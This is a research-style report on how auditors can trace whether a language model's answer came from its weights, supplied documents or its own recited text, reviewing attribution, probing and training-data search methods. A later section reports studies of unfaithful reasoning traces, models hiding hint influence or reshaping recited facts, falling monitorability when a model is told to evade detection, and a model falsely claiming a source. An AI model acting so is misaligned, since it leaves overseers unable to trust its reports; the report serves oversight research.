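### One label for the answer, or one for each step?

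The six cases support labelling each step rather than the whole answer, because the best label for writing the text often differs from the best label for giving the answer. The formula for recitation separates the two steps, with p(r | q) for writing and p(a | q, r) for reading, and different things can go wrong in each. Better recall would help a model that writes the wrong digits of pi, but not one that writes the right digits and then miscounts them.

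The argument for a single label is that readers need to know where an answer came from. Someone told that a model retrieved its answer from a passage will probably assume that the passage already existed. If the model had just written the passage, "retrieved" accurately describes the reading step but misleads about the source. On this view, a closed-book answer should be labelled by its ultimate source, the weights, no matter what the model wrote along the way. This rule is also easy to apply, because an auditor only needs to know that nobody supplied a document.

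But the same label would then apply to a recited software licence, the result of a calculation and a guess about a year. The label can also be wrong. In the penguin example, the model had no document, but its answer need not have come from the weights, because a person supplied the premises in the prompt.

Labelling steps is also difficult because a transcript doesn't show where one step ends and the next begins. Finding the tenth decimal and copying it could count as one step or two. An auditor can still combine the two approaches, using the tests to label each step and separately stating the source of the whole answer. For pi, the auditor could write that the model memorised the digits, found the place by counting, and had no source except the question and its weights.

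### Is recall a kind of reconstruction?

Both approaches assume that recall and inference are different. One objection is that a model computes every token from patterns learned from many texts and never fetches a stored sentence, because its weights don't hold sentences the way a database does. What looks like recall may therefore be reconstruction.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, give this objection some support. They count a training sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. But they point out that a model can reproduce a sequence perfectly "even if it never appeared during training", as long as the sequence follows a predictable pattern. For example, a model trained on enough numbered lists can continue a new one by counting up.

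They studied the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data, and sorted the memorised sequences into three classes:

- Recitation: the training data contains at least six copies of the sequence.
- Reconstruction: the sequence repeats itself or counts up.
- Recollection: neither applies.

"Recitation" has a much narrower meaning here than "any passage of recalled knowledge". Typical examples are software licences, religious texts and standard wording from web pages. Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model, but recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction hardly grew, which suggests that even the small models had learned to continue simple patterns.

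To test whether the classes reflected real differences, the researchers tried to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using features such as the number of copies and the rarity of the tokens. Predicting separately for each class mostly worked better than treating all sequences alike or dividing them automatically into three classes, although precision was low for recollection. Additional copies made memorisation more likely, but hardly mattered beyond five. The boundaries between the classes remain open to dispute. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trains neural networks to classify memorised text and compares many alternative groupings, some with a separate class for guesses.

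The objection is strongest for predictable text and much weaker for arbitrary facts. A model can't infer the date the Queen opened London Bridge from a general pattern, so a model that gives it reliably must have learned it from some text. But a model can still reconstruct part of an answer. The tenth king's full name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, shares the words "Bir Bikram Shah" with the seventh king's name, so a model with the list in its context could reconstruct that part and would need to recall little more than "Birendra".

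The 32-token test also doesn't suit answers to questions well. It gives the model the exact beginning of a training text and requires an exact continuation, so a model can fail it and still know every fact in the passage. Passing doesn't show that a particular text is responsible. Prashanth and colleagues concede that their recitation and reconstruction classes might largely disappear if memorisation were defined by the effect of removing a text from the training data. Recitation would disappear only because removing one copy of a licence leaves the others in place, but the loss of reconstruction would reflect a real difference, since the model doesn't need the text at all.

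### Models that mark their own steps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to label their steps as they write them. They made the training data in three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes a step-by-step solution to a question and marks each step as memory or reasoning.
2. It turns the memory steps into factual questions, such as what the games in the Roman Colosseum were.
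3. It answers these questions separately, and the answers replace the original memory steps.

The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to write such solutions, with a special marker before each step. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78.0% of questions correctly on StrategyQA, where each question requires several facts. It scored 69.4% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 76.7% after training with planning markers.

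GPT-4o-mini checked the labels by judging whether the memory steps contained factual knowledge and the reasoning steps contained reasoning. The table gives the percentage of labels it accepted for Llama 3.1 8B, after the training and with only a prompt containing one labelled example.

| Benchmark | Memory, trained | Memory, prompted | Reasoning, trained | Reasoning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
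| StrategyQA | 94 | 93 | 71 | 67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91 | 83 | 78 | 74 |
| TruthfulQA | 89 | 88 | 74 | 62 |

Training improved the labels on all three benchmarks, but the judge still rejected about a quarter of the reasoning labels. The distinction helped the models answer correctly. When the researchers shuffled the two markers during training, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.4% to 66.8% for Llama 2 7B.

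None of this shows that the model recalls in one kind of step and infers in the other. GPT-4o assigned the labels by reading the text, and a closely related model checked them. A model may infer something that reads like a recalled fact, such as a person's birth year estimated from the date of their first book, and it may have memorised something that reads like a calculation, such as "7 × 3 = 21". Jin and colleagues report that most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors came from reasoning rather than missing knowledge, but this conclusion depends on the same labels.

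People can also misjudge what a written step does. Liu and colleagues had two experts rate generated statements without knowing how each had affected T5's answer. The experts rated as helpful 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer, but also 21% of those that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Reading a statement gives good evidence of its effect, but doesn't replace changing the statement and checking the answer.

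### Memorisation token by token

A single step can combine memory and inference, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, measured memorisation for individual tokens. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 most probable tokens at a position and compares their probabilities with their frequencies in the training data:

score = ρ({P(x_i | context)}, {f(s, x_i)}), for i = 1 to 20

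Here f(s, x_i) is how often token x_i occurs together with the text s, and ρ is the rank correlation. The score is 1 if the more frequent tokens are always the more probable ones, and about 0 if frequency and probability are unrelated. Each token has three scores, which differ in the choice of s. The local score uses the words immediately before the token. The long-range score uses the most influential words in the prompt, and the mid-range score uses the most influential words in the model's earlier output. The source with the highest score counts as dominant.

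The researchers applied STIM to OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and searchable training data. Its tasks were to solve mathematical word problems, calculate formulas, count fruit in lists and capitalise book titles. In one counting problem, it wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. This suggests that the model wrote a common phrase instead of counting.

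Across the tasks, the local score was the highest for 44–67% of the wrong tokens, while the mid-range score, which concerns self-generated context, was the highest for 13–30%. In word problems, the mid-range share rose from 12.7% with ordinary numbers to 29.9% with unusual ones, such as numbers in binary. Correct steps tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual problems.

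Writing out steps can also interfere with recall, as it did with the book titles. With ordinary instructions, the model capitalised 87.5% of the titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it wrote out steps. Li and colleagues suggest that it could recall well-known titles whole, and that the steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

STIM treats a match between probability and frequency as memorisation. This is a big assumption, because a correct calculation can look like memory. A model that calculates 7 × 3 will favour "21", which is also the most frequent answer in the training data. The method also names a dominant source for every token, however weak the evidence. In another example, the researchers attributed a token to the prompt when its local score was −0.19 and its mid-range score was 0.09. The scores helped to find errors but were far from reliable. The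 highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random.

### The training documents behind an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closest to the strict test of memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a text. Instead of retraining, they estimated how the probability of an output would change if a document had slightly more weight in training. With θ for the model's weights, f for the log-probability of the output, L for the loss on document x, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence of the document is

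I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

A document has a large positive influence if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the output more probable.

They computed this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and for 5 million documents from the models' shared training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 mathematical questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The models answered the mathematical questions in written steps. The researchers then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer.

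| Answer among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The mathematical figures are low even though separate documents could supply the separate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. (The 7.4% seems slightly too high, since the researchers found only two such questions, which would be 5% of 40.)

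Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others, even when the numbers differed, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and applied them, rather than retrieving worked answers from their weights. In this report's terms, the factual answers look more memorised and the calculations more inferred.

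The 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers had little influence. Repetition may be a bigger problem, because so many pages state that 7 − 4 = 3 that no single one would have much influence, even if the model had memorised the answer. A library's opening year appears on few pages, so each could have a lot of influence. Some of the contrast between facts and arithmetic may therefore come from the number of copies. That wouldn't explain why the texts about slopes ranked so high, so those texts are better evidence for learned procedures.

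The factual result has limits too. The 55% doesn't measure how often a correct answer depends on a document that states it, because the researchers chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong. Their estimates also leave out fine-tuning and treat the attention heads as fixed, although those heads do much of the copying from context.

The models answered the factual questions without reciting a passage first. To study recitation with this method, a researcher could compute each document's influence on the passage and on the answer separately, taking f as log p(r | q) for the passage and log p(a | q, r) for the answer. If a model memorised the passage and then retrieved the answer from it, documents that state the fact should strongly influence the passage but have very little influence on the answer.

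## How can an auditor find out where such an answer came from?

Some tools measure how much a model's answer depends on the text in its context. After a recitation, such a tool can correctly show that the answer came from the context, even though the model wrote that text itself. An auditor who takes "context" to mean "document" would then wrongly conclude that the answer rests on an outside source. The auditor has to trace the text behind the answer back to the prompt, a supplied document or the weights.

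### Tracing one answer back

As an invented example, suppose that a user gives a model a museum leaflet about a bridge and asks in which year the bridge's designer turned 40. The leaflet names the designer, Ruth Hale, but contains no dates from her life. The model writes three sentences and then answers "1971":

1. "The leaflet names Ruth Hale as the designer."
2. "Ruth Hale was born in 1931."
3. "She turned 40 in 1971."

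If the auditor changes the year in the last sentence and the answer changes with it, the model read the answer from that sentence. A tool that traces only one step back would stop here, but the model calculated 1971 from two numbers, and the auditor can trace both. The 40 comes from the question in the prompt. The 1931 comes from the sentence about Hale's birth, which combines a name and a year. The model took the name from the leaflet, a supplied document, but the year appears in neither the question nor the leaflet. If the model also gives 1931 when the auditor asks about Hale in a new session, the year most likely came from the weights.

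The auditor can check the 40 and the name against what the user supplied, but has to look up the birth year elsewhere because it came only from the model.

Tracing the year to the weights is the weakest step, because it relies on ruling out every other source. If the leaflet mentioned that Hale finished university in 1953, the model might have estimated her birth year from that, and the auditor would have to change the date to find out. The model also presumably learned the year from some training text, so the weights are not the original source.

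### Removing parts of the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish two meanings of "source". Contributive attribution looks for the text that caused a model to write a statement, and corroborative attribution looks for text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence in a document, nothing in the document may support its claim, but the misread sentence still caused it. ContextCite looks for causes, in three steps:

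1. The software splits the supplied text into sentences and makes several copies, usually 32, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability.
2. For each copy, the model computes the probability of the response it originally gave.
3. A regression estimates how much each sentence contributed to that probability.

With v_i = 1 if a copy contains sentence i and 0 if it doesn't, and f(v) for the probability of the original response, the regression fits

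log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. The regression favours solutions with mostly zero weights, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 copies were enough for one 98-sentence text.

In one example, Llama 3 70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. ContextCite gave its highest score, 7.96, to a passage about the album and its second highest, 5.17, to a passage that listed his collaborations. The method can also detect malicious instructions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted some in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Running it takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original response.

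In the bridge example, however, ContextCite would probably find no source for "1971". It removes sentences from the leaflet but leaves the model's own earlier sentences in place. If the context still contains "She turned 40 in 1971", the model will answer 1971 with or without the leaflet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a document gives the birth year, ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the document but may find no source for the age.

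It would probably also find no source for "1931", this time correctly, because the year came from the weights. A result of "no source" can therefore mean either that the information came from the weights or that it came from a document by way of the model's own text.

An auditor could also treat the sentences of the trace as sources. ContextCite would then probably attribute the answer to "She turned 40 in 1971", which is correct but identifies only the immediate source. That sentence's score could still be too low, because the model can add 40 to 1931 without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when several sources contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are missing.

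Removal also doesn't distinguish sources from cues. If the auditor removes the name "Ruth Hale", the probability of "1931" will fall sharply even though the name doesn't contain the year, because the model needs the name to recall the year from its weights. The related facts in factual priming are cues in a similar way, so a high score for a recalled fact doesn't mean the fact contained the answer.

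Newer methods refine the measurement. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces selected tokens with a neutral marker and divides the resulting change in the response's score among them, so that the shares add up to the measured change. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, records one trace for each question and measures how changes to the input affect that trace's likelihood. Keeping the trace fixed allows a fair comparison of methods, but it can't show what the model would have written without the evidence, which is often what an auditor wants to know about a recitation.

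### Following the chain through several steps

According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, existing attribution tools tend to attribute a reasoning model's answer to its intermediate text instead of the original input. The paper's method, FlashTrace, therefore traces importance back through the reasoning step by step.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, call the failure "provenance collapse" and study it in long conversations where models use outside software. In one of them, a model told an airline customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. The claim depended on the customer's health reason and on a database record about the insurance. But a single attribution step gave its highest score to a later message that confirmed the booking was cancelled and didn't mention insurance.

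Tokengeist applies an attribution tool repeatedly to trace a claim to its original sources. It selects up to three earlier messages that best explain the claim, then does the same for each of those messages. A branch ends at a user message or the system's instructions. If a branch reaches software output, it continues from the request that produced that output. On simulated airline and retail conversations, one step with either of two attention-based tools found 18% of the original sources on average, and repeated steps found 87%.

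These figures measure agreement with reference chains that language models produced, only some of which people checked. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the chains don't describe what happened inside the model. A version of Tokengeist that only compared the meaning of messages, without looking inside any model, still found 76.5% of the original sources, although it was much worse at identifying the links between messages. So finding a plausible origin is easier than showing that the information travelled by a particular route.

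Tokengeist also treats each message as one unit, so it can't separate a recitation from its answer when both are in the same message, as they usually are. It can't trace an answer back to the model's weights either. By default, it picks the earlier message with the highest score, however low that score is, so it would attribute Hale's birth year to the question or the leaflet.

Other methods work within a single trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, estimates how each unit of a trace changes the probability of the units after it. One of the methods in *Thought Anchors* blocks attention to one sentence and measures the effect on every later sentence. In the bridge example, either method could link the year 1971 to the birth year. An auditor would still need a rule for deciding when a statement came from the weights. Requiring that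 no earlier text had any effect would be too strict, because of the problem of cues.

### Probes that separate weights from context

A probe, the kind of classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge, can also learn to identify an answer's source. Training one requires examples whose source is known, and these are hard to find. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses prompts that contradict what the model has learned. It labels answers that follow the prompt as contextual and answers that follow the model's training as parametric. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses the same approach and labels any other answer as "not defined".

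In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that such labels confuse the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. They avoided conflicts by leaving the model only one source. If the model could name a person or place without the Wikipedia passage, they removed every mention of the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Their probe then learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal vectors.

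On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes scored about 0.92 at the first token of the response and up to 0.96 at the last token of the name, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the probes' success. On a test with conflicting prompts, which were not in the new probes' training data, the new probes scored 0.77–0.81 and the older kind scored 0.64–0.76.

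Brink and colleagues also tested whether the probe relied on shortcuts. When they paired a known fact with an irrelevant passage, the probe still assigned 92% of the answers to the weights, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present. It did worse when an unrelated passage contained the answer, with a score of 0.72. When the model knew the answer and the passage also gave it, the probe assigned 87.1% of answers to the context. Nobody knows the true source in those cases, so this figure could reflect the model's tendency to use the context or the probe's tendency to assign answers to it.

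That last case is the closest to a recitation, because the model has just produced the fact from its weights and now also has it in context. A probe would probably classify "1971" as contextual, and correctly so. An auditor would learn more by applying the probe where the model first writes "1931", where it should identify the weights as the source. Brink and colleagues tested only supplied passages, so an auditor would first have to check that a probe works on text the model wrote itself. Each model also needs its own probe, and developers may have to retrain it whenever they update the model.

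### Matching text to the training data

Once an auditor has traced a recalled fact to the model's weights, they may want to find the training text behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all the training data of the open OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It finds every stretch of a response that appears word for word in the data, keeps the longest and rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes 4.5 seconds for an average response of about 460 tokens.

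For example, an OLMo model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system found documents containing those words. For web pages, it often gives the address too, so the user can judge whether the page is reliable. The documents vary in relevance. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

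A match shows that the passage exists in the training data, not that it caused the output. The model may have learned Hale's birth year from another page with different wording, or have pieced the sentence together from two pages. In one solution, an OLMo model calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and that step appears verbatim in its training data. But a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same line. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

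The lack of a match also proves little, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but for fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. Every renamed variable interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that occur in many files.

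Another approach measures how much of a text overlaps with a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) gives the formula for this measure, the QUIP-Score:

QUIP_C(x) = (fragments of x that appear in C) / (all fragments of x)

Here x is the text and C is the collection. Fragments are usually 25 characters long, and a new one starts at every character. In *According to* (2023), Weller and colleagues used the score to test prompts such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." These prompts raised both the overlap and the models' performance by 5–105%, depending on the model. Prompts that discouraged quoting generally lowered the overlap. *Verifiable by Design* describes Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote its pretraining data more often so that readers can check more of what it writes.

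A high score doesn't mean a passage is true. A passage of 200 characters contains 176 overlapping 25-character fragments. If a model copies it exactly except for one wrong digit in a year, the digit affects at most 25 of them, so the score is still about 86%, even though the error is in the fact the reader wants to know. The score also doesn't identify the source document, because it relies on a compact index that only tests whether a fragment is in the collection.

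The stricter goal, which *TRAK* (2023) calls fact tracing, is to find the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But the benchmark that *TRAK* uses counts a training text as correct if it expresses the same fact, even if that text didn't cause the model to state it. Influence estimates, like those of Ruis and colleagues for Cohere's models, come closer to measuring causes, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

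### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also follow recall inside the model. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) examines the vector at the end of a question, just before the model starts its answer. For questions about countries and continents, it uses the average vectors for Africa, Asia and Europe to define a space in which a vector's position indicates the continent. The researchers then delete other directions from the vector to test whether those directions contribute to the answer. A similar test in the bridge example might reveal whether the model already had the year 1971 available before it started writing. But the paper's test required a separate space for every model, layer and answer format, and it covers only one kind of fact.

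*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a more general score. It measures how much a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each position separately, changes the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers often associate these networks with stored facts, so the score should be higher when the model recalls 1931 than when it copies 1971, but it wouldn't identify which fact the network supplied.

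The forum post *Tracing causal structure in LLM generated text* maps links between the tokens that a small Qwen model writes. It contrasts this with Anthropic's "Dallas" example, which maps the computation inside a model as it works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An auditor may need both kinds of map for a recitation, because the link from the birth year to 1971 is in the text, but the link from Hale's name to her birth year is only in the network.

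The table shows what one would expect each kind of tool to find in the bridge example.

| Tool | Source of "1971" | Source of "1931" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the leaflet | None found | None found | Probabilities for a fixed response |
| Removing parts of the trace as well | The sentence with that year | Hale's name, which is only a cue | Probabilities for a fixed response |
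| Tokengeist | The question or the leaflet | The question or the leaflet, wrongly | The transcript and any open model |
| Source probe | Context | Weights | The model's internal vectors |
| Search of training text | Probably no relevant page | Pages with the same wording, if any | All the training data |
| Tracing inside the network | Copying from the trace | Recall prompted by the name | Weights and internal vectors |

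Someone who uses a commercial model through its website can see only the transcript. Tokengeist can analyse the transcript with a different, open model, but the open model's attention shows only how that model reads the text, and the commercial model may have used the text differently.

### Can the trace serve as a record?

Tracing an answer through the written text works only if the text shows the steps that mattered. But the filler experiments by Gekhman and colleagues showed that a model can do useful computation while it processes text that records none of it.

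Two studies from 2025 measured other omissions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, an auditor reading the trace would have missed the hint that changed the answer.

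These percentages show that an auditor can't assume a trace lists everything that influenced the answer. They don't measure how often traces omit recalled facts, because the hints were artificial and a model can use a hint without writing about it. A birth year that the model needs for a calculation is harder to leave out.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things, for example by size or date, then asked the same question with the two swapped. Models sometimes answered "yes" both times, or "no" both times, and gave plausible reasons for each answer. This happened systematically on 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only on 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended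 thinking.

In some of these pairs, a model changed the recited facts between the two answers, such as the date it gave for the same event. This suggests that a tendency towards "yes" or "no" influenced the facts, although a reader would assume that the facts determined the answer. The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but the true rates may be higher because the test detects a hidden influence only if it produces a contradiction.

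Developers have since replaced all these models. The most recent evidence concerns a related property, monitorability, which is the extent to which a trace contains evidence of a model's misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this definition from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the documentation reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths.

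OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the decrease and acknowledges that monitoring can fail. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that some OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

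A trace can conceal misbehaviour and still record recalled facts accurately, so these results are only weak evidence about ordinary factual questions. They are more relevant when a model has a reason to hide where it got information, for example if it used a file it had no permission to read.

Changes in architecture could make traces less complete. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concerns about looped transformers, which run their vectors through the same layers several times before writing a token. Each loop passes results from the last layers back to the first without producing any text, which a standard transformer can't do. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

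Many users never see the full trace. OpenAI has shown summaries instead of full traces since it introduced its reasoning models in 2024, and Google and Anthropic have also used summaries for some models. A model usually writes the summary, and it may leave out the sentence in which the birth year first appeared, or reword it so that a search of the training data matches the summary's wording instead of the original. An auditor who has only a summary can't edit the original trace or remove sentences from it, and would need the provider to supply the full text.

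### Why the source matters for safety

How to correct a false answer depends on its source. If the leaflet names the wrong designer, someone can replace it. If the model has learned the wrong birth year, deleting the sentence from the trace won't help for long, because the model will probably write it again in the next conversation. The developer has to supply a reliable document or change the weights. A developer who changes the weights also has to test the model on questions that use the fact as an intermediate step, since Shi found that models can state an edited fact and still not use it.

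Brink and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot gave a customer a false rule about bereavement fares. If the rule came from an outdated page in the chatbot's context, the airline had to correct the page. If it came from the weights, even a perfect set of pages might not have prevented the error. In their experiments, answers were up to 70% more likely to be wrong when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of correct knowledge in its weights, and about 30% more likely when it relied on its weights instead of the right passage.

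The source also matters when a model writes out private or hazardous text. If the user supplied the text, the output doesn't show a leak from the training data. If nobody supplied it, the developer needs to know whether the model memorised it, and which documents to remove before training the next model. A verbatim search can find exact copies but will miss paraphrases, and removing a few copies may change little if others remain. Making such a search public could also help people find private, copyrighted or toxic text in the training data, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge for OLMoTrace.

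An auditor may also need to judge whether a model used a source that it names. In an example that Cheng and colleagues found, a model answered "based on IMDb" without access to documents or search, so it can't have consulted IMDb. At most, it learned something from IMDb's pages during training. A plan to search the web in the model's trace is no better evidence, since models also write such plans when they can't search.

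If the named source was in the context, the auditor can remove it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the citation can still be accurate. ContextCite gives a low score to a document that supports a claim if the model produced the claim from its training instead of from the document. A reader can still use the citation to verify the claim, but an operator can't rely on the answer changing when the document does.
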